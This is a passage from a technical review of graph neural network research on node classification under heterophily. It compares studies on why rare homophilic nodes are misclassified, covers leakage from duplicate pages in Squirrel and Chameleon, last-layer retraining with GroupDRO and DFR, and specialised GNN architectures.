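Ness and colleagues conclude that class composition explains much of the apparent difficulty of rare homophilic nodes. This conclusion fits the results on Roman-empire better than those on arxiv-year, where the adjusted gaps are positive for all seven models. But most of the arxiv-year gaps are tiny, and only those for GCN and LINKX are clearly larger than the MLP's 0.015.

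The two arXiv graphs have the same papers, links and features, but one labels papers by subject and the other by year. The GCN's adjusted gap is 0.350 for rare heterophilic papers under the subject labels and 0.061 for rare homophilic papers under the year labels. The heterophilic group is larger, with 17.9% of the papers compared with 12.9%, so rarity alone cannot explain why its gap is almost six times as large. However, the two tasks also differ in their classes and training splits, which may also affect the gaps.

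Adjusting for class also does not remove other differences between nodes. Tail nodes may have fewer neighbours or less informative features than other nodes of the same class. Ness and colleagues say that the adjusted gaps have no causal interpretation.

### Whether Amazon-ratings is a fair test

The results on Amazon-ratings are the strongest evidence against rarity as the explanation, but they depend on what counts as heterophilic. The average local homophily is 0.38, below the 0.5 threshold for homophily. But there are five classes, so a product with 38% of its neighbours in its own class can still have more neighbours there than in any other. If the other 62% were spread evenly, each of the other four classes would have 15.5%.

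A GNN trained on such products could learn to predict the most common class among a product's neighbours. Products that share a class with at least three quarters of their neighbours would then be the easiest to classify, however rare they were.

*A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* reports a measure that takes the classes into account, called adjusted homophily:

adjusted homophily = (h − e) / (1 − e)

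Here h is edge homophily and e is the share of links that would join nodes of the same class by chance, given each class's total number of links. Adjusted homophily is zero when h equals e. On Amazon-ratings, h is 0.38 and adjusted homophily is 0.14, which implies that e is about 0.28. Products therefore link to their own class more often than they would by chance.

The Roman-empire dataset has an adjusted homophily of −0.05, so same-class links are rarer than expected by chance. This makes it a better test of whether learning a heterophilic pattern harms homophilic nodes, and the results on it are mixed.

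The theories of Mao and Loveland concern graphs with two classes, where a model trained on a heterophilic graph can learn to reverse the neighbours' evidence. A model doesn't need to learn this reversal on Amazon-ratings. The results there refute the claim that rare nodes are always hard, but not the claim that nodes are hard when their neighbours contradict the rule a model has learned.

The Amazon-ratings results also conflict with those of Mao and colleagues, who found that feature-only models beat a GCN on the homophilic products. Ness and colleagues measured an accuracy gap of −0.438 for the GCN and −0.159 for the MLP, so the GCN's lead over the MLP was 28 points larger on the tail than on the whole test set. Platonov and colleagues tested similar models on the same splits, and their GCN led the feature-only model by about 3 points overall, so the lead on the tail was probably about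 30 points.

Overall accuracy cannot explain the disagreement. Mao and colleagues report 49.0% for their GCN and 45.9% for their MLP, almost the same as the 48.7% and 45.9% that Platonov and colleagues found. Some of the disagreement may come from how the nodes were grouped, since Mao and colleagues used ranges 0.2 wide, but it remains largely unexplained.

### Swapping neighbours without retraining

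Ness and colleagues also tested what happens when the neighbours of rare nodes change. They used GCN and GraphSAGE models they had trained on PubMed, ogbn-arxiv and arxiv-year, and kept the weights and node features fixed.

They selected 5% of the tail nodes, then 10%, and so on up to all of them. They then swapped links to move each selected node's homophily by one neighbour towards the graph's average. This gave each selected node one more neighbour from its own class on PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, and one fewer on arxiv-year.

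Any swap could disturb a model, so they also made a control graph with the same number of swaps but no change in the selected nodes' homophily. Neither set of swaps changed any node's degree. At each step, they made five such pairs of graphs and tested all 30 trained copies of each model on them.

Compared with the control, the swaps raised tail macro-F1 on PubMed and ogbn-arxiv and lowered it on arxiv-year, whatever share of the tail they changed. The arxiv-year result is more surprising because the swaps moved the rare papers towards the usual level of homophily, but the models did worse on them. Under Loveland and colleagues' two-class theorem, a model trained on a heterophilic graph should do better on such nodes as their homophily falls, if nodes have enough neighbours.

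The experiment shows that neighbours' labels affect a trained model's predictions even when the node's degree and own features stay the same. It does not test whether rarity during training matters, because every model learned from the same labelled nodes, with the same mix of common and rare patterns. The rule the models applied to the altered nodes could be a result of that mix.

The altered papers may also have had unusual neighbourhoods even though their homophily was more typical. The classes in arxiv-year are years of publication, and papers probably tend to cite work from particular earlier years. A swap that brought in a neighbour from some other year would have moved the paper towards the average homophily without giving it the usual mix of neighbours.

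The size of the change also depends on degree. A swap can move local homophily from 0 to 1 for a PubMed paper with one neighbour, but by only 0.05 for a paper with 20 neighbours. The average effect could therefore come mainly from nodes with few neighbours.

Mao and colleagues retrained their GCN each time they added links to the Squirrel dataset, so their experiment is closer to a test of mismatch between training and test nodes, although the dataset itself has a serious problem.

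### Repeated pages in Squirrel and Chameleon

In the Wikipedia networks Squirrel and Chameleon, the classes are bands of average monthly traffic. Platonov and colleagues found that more than half of the nodes in each network are duplicates, which share their exact traffic figure and neighbours with other nodes. One group in Squirrel has 48 nodes with a traffic figure of 370,193 and the same 15 neighbours. A group of duplicates in Chameleon has 92 nodes.

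So many separate pages are very unlikely to have identical traffic. Platonov and colleagues suspect that each group represents one real page, because almost every group matches a single node that has the same outgoing links plus some incoming ones. The duplicates have only outgoing links, and their word features can differ.

Nodes from the same group appear in both the training and test sets. A model can therefore predict a test node's label by matching that node's neighbours to those of a training node, without learning anything general about how neighbours relate to traffic.

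| | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|
| All nodes | 5,201 | 2,277 |
| Duplicates | 2,978 | 1,387 |
| GraphSAGE accuracy on duplicates | 51.7% | 74.9% |
| GraphSAGE accuracy on other nodes | 34.7% | 46.2% |
| GCN accuracy after removing duplicates | 39.5% | 40.9% |
| Feature-only accuracy after removing duplicates | 36.6% | 36.7% |

Removing the duplicates also changed which models did best. FSGNN, a GNN that selects among features from different distances, fell from 68.9% to 35.9% on Squirrel, and from first place to tenth out of 17 models.

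Removing the duplicates greatly weakens the earlier evidence that GNNs learn a useful heterophilic pattern on Squirrel and Chameleon. Mao and colleagues chose these graphs partly because GNNs beat feature-only models on them overall, and their GCN led the MLP by 25 points on Squirrel. When Platonov and colleagues tested the filtered version, the GCN led by only 3 points. The two leads are not directly comparable, because Platonov and colleagues kept the direction of the links, and their GCN reached only 39.1% on Squirrel even with the duplicates.

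Duplicates can also distort comparisons between homophily groups. Nodes with the same class and neighbours have the same local homophily, so a set of duplicates falls entirely in one group. Mao and colleagues report that only 71 of Squirrel's nodes have local homophily above 0.5. A single set of 48 duplicates would make up most of a group that small. Depending on which group the duplicates fall in, the leak could create a performance gap between groups or hide one.

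Many researchers still use the original versions of Squirrel and Chameleon. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) uses them for its main results because they are standard, and reports results on the filtered versions separately. Its GCN scored 34.8% on filtered Squirrel and 35.6% on filtered Chameleon.

Without Squirrel and Chameleon, little of the earlier evidence on heterophilic graphs remains. Wisconsin has only 251 nodes, and Loveland and colleagues had to leave out its upper homophily ranges. Twitch-gamers, another graph that Mao and colleagues use, has an average local homophily of 0.556, so it is not heterophilic by the usual threshold. The studies disagree about Amazon-ratings. The best remaining support comes from arxiv-year, where Loveland and colleagues and Ness and colleagues both found that a GCN did worse on the rare homophilic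 papers.

### How the earlier view can reply

One possible reply is that the studies compare different nodes. In a heterophilic graph, Mao and colleagues count a node with 60% of its neighbours in its own class as a minority node, but on Amazon-ratings and arxiv-year it falls outside the tail. Loveland and colleagues note that nodes with extreme homophily can be easier to classify in some settings, so a study that looks only at those nodes could miss hard nodes with intermediate homophily.

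This probably explains only part of the disagreement. Ness and colleagues also plotted macro-F1 across 12 narrower ranges. Scores generally rose with homophily on every graph except Roman-empire, where the plot was too noisy to interpret.

The models differ too. The GCN that Ness and colleagues used has residual connections, which give a node's own features a second route through the model. Loveland and colleagues' second theorem suggests that this should reduce the effect of a shift in homophily, so results from this GCN may understate the problem for simpler GCNs.

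The theory suggests that this protection is limited, however. For a model with separate weights for a node and its neighbours, Loveland and colleagues find that a shift of α in local homophily changes the score for the right class by b′α and the score for the wrong class by −b′α, where

b′ = d²(2h − 1) / (1 + d²(2h − 1)²)

With a graph homophily of h = 0.2 and d = 10 neighbours, b′ is −1.62, compared with −2 for the simplified GCN. The local homophily above which the model misclassifies every node rises from 0.45 to about 0.51, so it now gets nodes with five same-class neighbours right but still gets those with six or more wrong. A residual GCN is not identical to this model, but the example shows that keeping a node's own features need not remove the effect.

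The results on Roman-empire also count against this reply. GraphSAGE had the largest gap there, even though it keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours' average and has the same residual design. This may be because it learned the common pattern well, since a model that makes good use of that pattern can lose more accuracy on nodes that break it. In Platonov and colleagues' tests, GraphSAGE classified 85.7% of the words correctly, compared with 73.7% for the GCN.

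The strongest evidence that rarity itself makes nodes hard to classify comes from Loveland and colleagues, who varied rarity directly in synthetic graphs. Highly homophilic nodes were easy to classify in graphs where they were common but often hard in graphs where they were rare. The performance gaps also shrank when more nodes had unusual levels of homophily. Ness and colleagues have no comparable experiment because each of their real graphs has a fixed mix of patterns.

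The synthetic graphs have only two classes, however, so a model can learn to classify low-homophily nodes by predicting the opposite of their neighbours' class. With more classes, a neighbour from a different class may reveal little about a node's class. Loveland and colleagues show that rarity can make homophilic nodes hard to classify, but not how often it does so in real graphs.

### What each side can still claim

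Ness and colleagues' results support the claim that rarity alone does not make a node hard. On Amazon-ratings, the rare homophilic products were much easier than the rest, and adjusting for class made the difference larger. The results also support the claim that there is only weak evidence that homophilic nodes are hard in real heterophilic graphs, especially when Squirrel and Chameleon are excluded.

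Heterophily does not always make nodes hard to classify. About 90% of the words in Roman-empire have fewer than a quarter of their neighbours in their own class, but GraphSAGE still classifies most of them correctly, and its accuracy is far above the 65.9% of a feature-only model.

Loveland and Mao can still claim that the mix of patterns in training affects which nodes a GNN gets wrong. The synthetic graphs directly support this, and the GCN's gap on arxiv-year is consistent with it. But Loveland and Mao cannot claim that GNNs do worse on the rare pattern in every graph, or that the effect is as strong for homophilic nodes as for heterophilic ones.

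Both sets of results make sense if nodes are hard when the model's learned rule infers the wrong class from their neighbours. Rarity matters because common patterns have more influence on that rule. But in a graph with many classes, the rule may still work better for homophilic nodes even when average homophily is low.

A direct test would use a real graph with a clear heterophilic pattern, such as Roman-empire, and retrain the model with different shares of homophilic nodes among the labeled training nodes. The links, test nodes, class proportions and number of labels would stay the same. If rarity in training is the cause, accuracy on homophilic test nodes should rise as the share of homophilic training nodes grows.

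## Whether aggregation loses the information or the classifier leaves it unused

When a GNN infers the wrong class from a node's neighbours, the error could come from its encoder or its classifier. The encoder turns each node's features and links into a list of numbers, called the node's representation. The classifier then uses boundaries between representations to separate the classes. If aggregation in the encoder gives nodes of different classes the same representation, no boundary can separate them. If their representations still differ, a new boundary could correct some of the errors without changing the encoder.

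Mao and colleagues emphasise aggregation's effect on the representation, but they also note that a classifier can do badly because its labelled examples are biased towards the majority.

### Two cases with the same neighbours

In the earlier two-class example, the neighbours' average has an expected value of 0.6 for both a majority node of class 1 and a minority node of class 2. If a model keeps only that average, a prediction that is right for one is wrong for the other, so the accuracies of the two groups add up to 100% whatever the classifier.

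If the model also keeps each node's own feature, which averages +1 in class 1 and −1 in class 2, the same two nodes have expected representations of (1, 0.6) and (−1, 0.6). A classifier can then tell many such nodes apart.

Even so, the classifier with the best average accuracy misclassifies more than half of the minority nodes. When a node's neighbours average near 0.6, class 1 is nine times as likely as class 2, because majority nodes are nine times as common as minority nodes. The node's own feature, x, multiplies those odds by e^(2x), so the classifier predicts class 2 only when x is below about −1.1. Minority nodes of class 2 have an average feature of −1, and fewer than half of them fall below that threshold.

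| What the classifier receives | What training weights equally | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' average | Every node | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Neighbours' average | The two groups | 50% | 50% |
| Own feature and neighbours' average | Every node | 98% | 47% |
| Own feature and neighbours' average | The two groups | 84% | 84% |

With equal weight on the two groups, the neighbours' average no longer favours either class, so the classifier relies on the node's own feature. Minority accuracy rises by 37 points, but accuracy over all nodes falls from 93% to 84%. The original classifier was the best one for average accuracy, a goal that gives the minority little weight.

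### Dividing an accuracy gap in two

Bao, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Matcha*, give a formal version of this distinction. They consider a GNN that learns from one graph and then classifies the nodes of another, and they split its loss of accuracy into two parts:

- Representation degradation is the accuracy on the first graph minus the best accuracy that any new classifier could reach on the second, with the encoder frozen.
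- Classifier bias is that best accuracy minus the accuracy of the original classifier on the second graph.

Their model adds γ times the neighbours' average to a node's own features. With two classes whose feature means lie a distance r on either side of zero, the best classifier's accuracy is

Φ( √(d / (d + γ²)) × |1 + γ(2h − 1)| × r )

where d is the degree, h is the homophily and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal value is below x. Take d = 10, r = 1 and γ = 6, which is the best γ for a graph with homophily of 0.8. Accuracy on that graph is 98%. On a graph with homophily of 0.6 it is 85%, and a new classifier would not help, so the whole loss is representation degradation.

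Bao and colleagues conclude that changes in homophily and degree harm the representation and not the classifier, but their proof covers only graphs whose homophily stays above one half. If homophily falls to 0.2, the expression inside the absolute value changes sign, so the original classifier gets only 11% of nodes right, while one with its predictions reversed would get 89%. About 10 percentage points of the lost accuracy come from representation degradation and about 77 from classifier bias.

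This result does not apply directly to groups within one graph. The second graph can have its own classifier, but majority and minority nodes in the same graph normally share one, so reversing its decision boundary would improve accuracy on the minority nodes but severely reduce it on the majority.

Bao and colleagues trained a GNN on synthetic graphs with a homophily of 0.8 and applied it to graphs with a homophily of 0.2, where its accuracy was 73.6%. Three general-purpose adaptation methods, which mainly refine the decision boundary, raised this to between 73.9% and 76.0%. Changing how the model weights a node's own features and those of nodes at different distances raised it to 89.7%. This suggests that the representation was the larger problem. But none of the methods used labels from the new graph, so they may have missed a better boundary that could be found with those labels.

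### Retraining only the last layer

One way to look for unused information is to freeze a trained model and fit a new classifier to its representations. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, did this for image and text models. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
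2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small dataset in which every group is equally common.

Waterbirds is a set of images in which waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land. An ordinary network was 98.1% accurate on average but only 74.9% accurate on the worst group. Replacing the last layer raised accuracy on the worst group to 92.9% and lowered the average to 94.2%. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its original last layer gave too much weight to the background.

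Even a network whose training images all had the expected background could recognise birds. It classified 38.4% of the worst group correctly on the usual test images, and 94% once Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Its earlier training on a large general image collection probably helped. However, the new last layer was much worse at recovering the class of a hard picture in artificial images where a much simpler digit always predicted that class.

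Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining the last layer gave no improvement when the retraining data had the same group balance as the original data. The benefit of retraining came mainly from better balance between groups.

Graphs are a harder case than Waterbirds for two reasons. An image network receives the bird and the background as separate pixels, whereas a GNN may average away a node's own features before the classifier can use them. A background also has nothing to do with a bird's species, but neighbours are often good evidence of a node's class, so ignoring them hurts performance, as the fall from 93% to 84% in the example shows.

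### How GroupDRO changes the weights

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) changes the balance between groups during training instead of selecting a balanced dataset. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, whereas GroupDRO, as developed in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss.

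In the version that Ness and colleagues use for GNNs, each group g has a weight q(g), and all groups start with the same weight. After each training step, the weights change according to the groups' average losses L(g):

new q(g) = q(g) × exp(0.01 × L(g)) / sum over groups j of q(j) × exp(0.01 × L(j))

The model then minimises the weighted sum of the group losses. Suppose a rare group and a common group each have a weight of 0.5, and their losses are 1.5 and 0.5. The update multiplies the rare group's weight by e^0.015, or 1.0151, and the common group's by e^0.005, or 1.0050. Dividing them by their sum gives weights of 0.5025 and 0.4975. If the losses stayed that far apart for 100 steps, the rare group's weight would reach 0.73.

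At first, the equal starting weights matter more than the updates. On PubMed, Ness and colleagues use their four ranges of local homophily as groups, so each range starts with a quarter of the total weight. If the training nodes fall into these ranges in the same proportions as the whole graph, a paper in the rare tail counts 5.4 times as much as one in the highest range. The smallest group is the range just above the tail, and a paper there counts 28 times as much as one in the highest range.

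GroupDRO can fail when a network is large enough to memorise its training data. On a set of celebrity photographs, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks that classified almost every training image correctly in every group, so GroupDRO had almost no loss to rebalance. Accuracy on the worst test group was 41.1% with both ordinary training and GroupDRO. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised the GroupDRO result to 86.7%. With the same penalty, ordinary training scored only 37.8% on the worst group, though its average accuracy was 2.3 points higher than GroupDRO's. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also warns that a low training loss on minority groups does not guarantee good test accuracy.

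### Retraining GNNs on PubMed and ogbn-arxiv

Ness and colleagues applied these ideas to the models they had used to compare common and rare nodes. They divided each GNN into an encoder, which uses the graph, and a head, which does not. The head has one hidden layer and a final linear layer. They then used GroupDRO to retrain the final layer alone, the whole head, or the full model from scratch.

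The table gives macro-F1 on PubMed's rare tail, averaged over 30 runs. The last column comes from a version of DFR, which also changes only the final layer.

| Model | Original | Final layer | Whole head | Full model | Final layer, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.512 | 0.537 | 0.620 | 0.634 | 0.551 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.532 | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.694 | 0.629 |
| ACM-GCN | 0.557 | 0.562 | 0.575 | 0.658 | 0.593 |

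Replacing only the GCN's final layer helped only slightly, but replacing its whole head worked almost as well as replacing the whole model. The frozen encoder must therefore have retained information that the original head did not pass to the final layer in a usable form. GraphSAGE improved considerably with only a new final layer, while ACM-GCN improved little until its encoder changed too.

A new head raised the tail score by 0.108 for the GCN and 0.156 for GraphSAGE, but by only 0.021 for the MLP, so these gains are not a general benefit of retraining.

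To compare models, Ness and colleagues define the recovered share:

recovered share = (tail score after partial retraining − original tail score) / (tail score after full retraining − original tail score)

For the GCN on PubMed, it is 21% for the final layer and 89% for the head. They interpret the share only when full retraining raises the tail score by at least 0.03, and count a result as significant only when the 95% interval for the gain from partial retraining excludes zero. Seventeen combinations of GNN and graph meet both conditions:

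| Graph | Combinations that qualify | Final layer recovers over 70% | Head recovers over 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Roman-empire | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| arxiv-year | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Amazon-ratings | 0 | – | – |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 13 |

A new head can recover a high share of what full retraining does and still leave most of the tail gap open. On PubMed, the new head raised the GCN's tail score by 0.108, or 30% of its 0.364 gap. A new head can also recover more than full retraining. On ogbn-arxiv, a new head for GPR-GNN recovered 173% of what full retraining did.

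Ness and colleagues found a consistent trade-off, in which these gains on the tail often came with a lower score on the rest of the test set. Their procedure may have made the trade-off worse, because they chose which stage of retraining to keep using only its validation score on the tail.

### Uneven results on heterophilic graphs

Only 5 of the 17 qualifying combinations come from the three heterophilic graphs. On Roman-empire, a new head raised the tail scores of H2GCN, GPR-GNN, ACM-GCN and LINKX by 0.045 to 0.064. But the MLP, which does no aggregation, gained 0.061, so the improvement may have little to do with aggregation. GraphSAGE, which had the largest tail gap there, gained nothing from a new final layer or a new head.

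On arxiv-year, a new head raised the GCN's tail score by 0.086, while full retraining raised it by 0.022. The gain from full retraining is too small for the recovered share to count, even though the new head clearly helped.

Amazon-ratings is not a suitable test of recovery because its rare homophilic products were already easier to classify than the rest. GroupDRO gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, which in this dataset are probably the heterophilic products. Training a new final layer lowered the GCN's tail score by 0.245, and retraining the whole network lowered it by 0.150. These drops are evidence about the training objective, not about what the representation contains.

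### Other ways to rebalance the classifier

The gain from retraining depended strongly on the method. Fitting a new final layer raised ACM-GCN's tail score on PubMed by 0.005 with GroupDRO and by 0.036 with DFR. DFR also did better than GroupDRO with a whole new head, although such a head could in principle reproduce the DFR solution. GroupDRO therefore failed to find a better classifier that the frozen representation could support. However, DFR had the advantage of fitting the new layer to validation nodes, which the original model had not trained on.

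Ness and colleagues also tried FG-CCDB, which removes the statistical link between class and homophily range. It gives a node in range b and class y the weight

w(b, y) = n(b) × n(y) / (N × n(b, y))

where each n counts the training nodes in that range, class or combination, and N is the total. This made much less difference than GroupDRO. A new head raised the tail scores of the three models in the PubMed table by 0.008 to 0.043, and a new final layer slightly lowered the GCN's.

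The formula suggests a reason. It changes the mix of classes within each range but not the range's total weight, so the rare tail still has little influence on training. GroupDRO and DFR both give rare ranges more weight. This fits Hill and colleagues' finding that balance between groups accounts for most of the benefit of retraining.

All these methods need each training node's local homophily, which is usually unknown outside a diagnostic experiment. *Leveraging Invariant Principle for Heterophilic Graph Structure Distribution Shifts* (2024) also describes the groups in heterophilic graphs as unknown and hard to identify.

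### Related evidence on rare classes and spurious features

Other work on graphs has found weak classifiers on top of useful representations. *Geometric Imbalance in Semi-Supervised Node Classification* (2023) made half of the classes rare in the training data for Cora and an Amazon product network. An unsupervised method applied to the GNN's representations predicted classes more accurately than the GNN's trained classifier. Both became less accurate when the imbalance was extreme, so the representations may have become less useful too. Rare classes also differ from rare neighbourhoods, because a node of a rare class can have a typical neighbourhood.

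*SCL-GNN* (Zhang and Dai, 2026) studies spurious correlations between node features and classes. In its example, a GNN learns to associate being a student with studying AI, and then misclassifies an AI researcher who works in industry. The method treats a correlation as spurious when part of a representation is strongly statistically dependent on the predicted class scores but has little influence on them. It then adjusts the model's weights to reduce such correlations. On a version of PubMed with artificial spurious features, it reached 91.6% accuracy under the larger of two shifts, compared with 88.5% for the best rival method.

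This supports the general claim that GNNs can learn unreliable shortcuts, but Zhang and Dai do not compare nodes by local homophily. Their method also changes the weights that produce the representation, so its success does not show whether a new classifier alone would have been enough.

### Why a higher tail score is ambiguous

According to Ness and colleagues, successful retraining shows that the information was present, but failed retraining doesn't show that it was absent, because the retraining itself may have gone wrong. The ACM-GCN results support this caution. Overfitting is another possible cause of failure, since the GCN and GraphSAGE had no penalty on large weights. Sagawa and colleagues found such a penalty important for GroupDRO on images.

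A high recovered share can also be misleading. In the model that keeps only the neighbours' average, weighting the two groups equally raises minority accuracy from 0.4% to 50%. Retraining the full model with equal weights cannot do better, because its input is still only the average. The recovered share is therefore 100%, even though the representation contains nothing that distinguishes a majority node of one class from a minority node of the other. The classifier gains accuracy on the minority only by misclassifying more majority nodes.

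The recovered share compares a frozen encoder with a retrained encoder of the same design, so it misses any information that both lose. It therefore cannot measure what aggregation discards, but it can show whether training the encoder differently would have helped. For the GCN on PubMed, this would have helped little, since retraining the encoder as well as the head added only 0.014.

On PubMed, the GCN's macro-F1 on the rare tail was 0.512 before any retraining, which suggests that its representations kept more than the average of a node's neighbours. In the two-class example, a model given only that average misclassifies almost the entire minority.

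This is unsurprising because the residual GCN and the other five GNNs all have some way to pass on a node's own features. The experiments therefore show that such models often retain useful information about rare nodes, but not whether plain aggregation, as in the original GCN, destroys it.

One could test this directly by training a GCN without residual connections, freezing its encoder, and fitting new classifiers that put increasing weight on the rare nodes. The important result would be the accuracies on common and rare nodes taken together. In the two-class example, equal weighting gives accuracies that add up to 100% if the encoder keeps only the neighbours' average, and to 168% if it also keeps the node's own feature.

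## Whether one model can serve every kind of node

Giving rare nodes more weight in training often lowers accuracy on common ones. Researchers have tried two kinds of design that might avoid this trade-off. One keeps a single model for all nodes but lets it use more than an average of each node's neighbours. The other processes nodes differently according to their surroundings, for example by choosing between several models for each node. Much of the evidence for both is average accuracy, which can rise without any gain on rare nodes.

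### Four alternatives to plain averaging

H2GCN, GPR-GNN, ACM-GCN and LINKX each keep information that a plain average loses. D, the cardiology paper with mixed neighbours, shows how they differ.

H2GCN stores side by side a node's own features, those of its neighbours, and those of nodes exactly two links away. D's features are (5, 1), its neighbours average (3, 3), and the papers two links away (B, C and G) average (3.3, 2.7). The classifier can weight each pair separately. H2GCN also adjusts for the number of links, which this example ignores. A second round summarises both averages again, so the version that Ness and colleagues tested ends with seven blocks of numbers per node: one from the node itself, two from the first round and four from the second.

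GPR-GNN first passes each node's own features through a small neural network. It then averages the results over neighbours repeatedly, and adds up the outcomes:

representation = γ(0)H(0) + γ(1)H(1) + ... + γ(10)H(10)

H(k) is the result after k rounds of averaging, and each γ is a trained weight. A negative weight lets a neighbour's features count against a class, but the weights are the same for every node in the graph. For class 1 in the earlier two-class example, adding a node's own feature to its neighbours' average gives an expected value of 1.6 for the majority and 0.4 for the minority. Subtracting the neighbours' average swaps the two values. Addition classifies 94% of majority nodes and 65% of minority nodes correctly, compared with 84% of both when the node's own feature is used alone.

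ACM-GCN can treat the two groups differently because it weights its three channels separately for each node. The channels are the average over the node and its neighbours, the difference between the node and that average, and the node's own features. For D these are (3.5, 2.5), (1.5, −1.5) and (5, 1). Although ACM-GCN is a single model, it does some of what a collection of specialised models would do.

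LINKX combines D's own features with D's row in the table of links, which has a 1 for A, E and F and a 0 for every other paper. The model can therefore learn that papers linked to E tend to be about genetics, but only if enough labelled papers link to E.

Giving a node's own features a separate path through a GNN does not always help. In *Mixture of Weak & Strong Experts on Graphs*, Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2023) added such a path to each GCN layer, and average accuracy fell on all five graphs they tested, by 0.9 to 5.6 points. The same change to GIN, a GNN that sums neighbours' features, raised accuracy on three of the graphs and lowered it on the other two.

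### Whether separate weights reduce sensitivity

Loveland and colleagues expect performance to drop less at nodes with unusual local homophily when a model has separate weights for a node and its neighbours. The derivation of their second theorem shows when this holds.

A class 1 training node has a lean of 1 from its own features and a total lean of m = d(2h − 1) from its neighbours, where d is the degree and h the homophily of the training nodes. The model needs a weight w(1) for the node and a weight w(2) for its neighbours, such that

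w(1) + m × w(2) = 1

Many pairs of weights satisfy this. Loveland and colleagues use the pseudo-inverse, which selects the pair with the smallest sum of squares:

w(1) = 1 / (1 + m²) and w(2) = m / (1 + m²)

A shift of α in a test node's homophily adds 2dα to its neighbours' total lean. This changes its score for the right class by b′α, where b′ is the coefficient given earlier, written here in terms of m:

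b′ = dm / (1 + m²)

For the simplified GCN, which uses the same weights for a node and its neighbours, the corresponding number is b = d / (1 + m). The larger the number, ignoring its sign, the more a shift in homophily changes the scores. For nodes with ten neighbours, the values are:

| Homophily of the training nodes | Shared weights (b) | Separate weights (b′) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2.00 | −1.62 |
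| 0.4 | −10.00 | −4.00 |
| 0.6 | 3.33 | 4.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.43 | 1.62 |

Separate weights make the model less sensitive in the two heterophilic cases and more sensitive in the two homophilic ones. In general, the formulas make b′ smaller in magnitude than b whenever h is below 0.5, and larger whenever h is above 0.5 and m is greater than 1. With ten neighbours, m is greater than 1 when h is above 0.55.

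In their appendix, Loveland and colleagues compare the two numbers at six degrees from 1 to 25 and across the full range of homophily. They describe the results as predominantly favouring separate weights. By their formulas, separate weights are less sensitive in about 62% of the combinations of degree and homophily. These include every heterophilic combination but only about a quarter of the homophilic ones, so the results do not support a general claim about both kinds of graph.

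Separate weights let a model rely more on whichever signal is stronger in training. At a homophily of 0.8, the neighbours' combined signal is six times as strong as the node's own, so the model gives it six times the weight. A test node with two of its ten neighbours in its own class then scores 0.03 for the right class, compared with 0.14 under shared weights.

The result also depends on the choice of weights. Setting w(1) to 1 and w(2) to 0 fits the training nodes equally well and classifies every test node correctly, whatever its homophily, but the pseudo-inverse gives different weights.

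### Information from more distant nodes

When a node has unusual neighbours, the nodes further away may be more typical. Only one of D's three neighbours shares its class, but two of the three papers exactly two links away do.

Mao and colleagues tested whether models that use information from more distant neighbors do better on such nodes. They compared the accuracy of a GCN with that of GPR-GNN, APPNP and GCNII at different levels of local homophily on PubMed, ogbn-arxiv, Chameleon and Squirrel. The deeper models beat the GCN mainly on minority nodes and did slightly worse on majority nodes. This is direct evidence about rare patterns, although duplicate pages in Chameleon and Squirrel make the results on those two datasets less reliable.

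To explain the gain, Mao and colleagues paired each minority test node with the training node whose features were closest. They compared the pair's homophily among direct neighbours and among more distant nodes, and found that the difference tended to shrink with distance. The labelled paper with features closest to D's is E. D and E have homophily of 1/3 and 2/3 among direct neighbours, but 2/3 and 1/2 among papers two links away, so the difference falls from 1/3 to 1/6.

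But the deeper models also preserve more of a node's own features. GCNII has extra connections that carry them forward, while GPRGNN and APPNP process them before averaging. In another test, Mao and colleagues trained only on majority nodes and tested only on minority nodes. On PubMed, GCNII scored 67.8% and the GCN 51.0%, but a plain MLP, which ignores neighbours, scored 68.4%. GCNII's advantage over the GCN there could come entirely from relying less on neighbours. A clearer test would keep the handling of a node's own features fixed and change only the number of hops.

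### Specialised designs on common and rare nodes

Loveland and colleagues' experiments support the specialised designs more strongly than their theorem does. On their synthetic graphs, all nine GNNs scored similarly overall. Standard models such as GCN often did better on nodes whose local homophily was close to the graph's overall level, while designs for heterophily did better on nodes far from it, by up to 0.5 in F1. LINKX was competitive with the others even though it does not average features. On five real graphs, the specialised designs again tended to perform more evenly, and Loveland and colleagues concluded that these designs helped across nearly all ranges of local homophily.

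In 2026, Ness and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent benefit. The table shows the macro-F1 tail gap of each specialised design minus that of their GCN. A negative number means the specialised design has a smaller gap.

| Design | PubMed | ogbn-arxiv | Roman-empire | Amazon-ratings | arxiv-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2GCN | −0.064 | −0.031 | +0.121 | +0.216 | −0.070 |
| GPR-GNN | −0.013 | −0.027 | +0.102 | −0.011 | −0.085 |
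| ACM-GCN | −0.031 | −0.107 | +0.059 | +0.200 | −0.094 |

All three designs have smaller gaps than the GCN on the two homophilic graphs. Most of these reductions are small compared with the GCN's gaps of 0.364 on PubMed and 0.332 on ogbn-arxiv. The largest is on ogbn-arxiv, where ACM-GCN removes about a third of the gap.

A smaller gap is only useful if it comes from better performance on rare nodes, not worse performance on common ones. On PubMed, ACM-GCN does improve on rare nodes, scoring 0.557 on the rare tail compared with 0.512 for the GCN, and its score on the whole test set is also slightly higher. But the MLP still beats every GNN on the rare tails of both homophilic graphs, so none of these designs avoids the harm from misleading neighbours.

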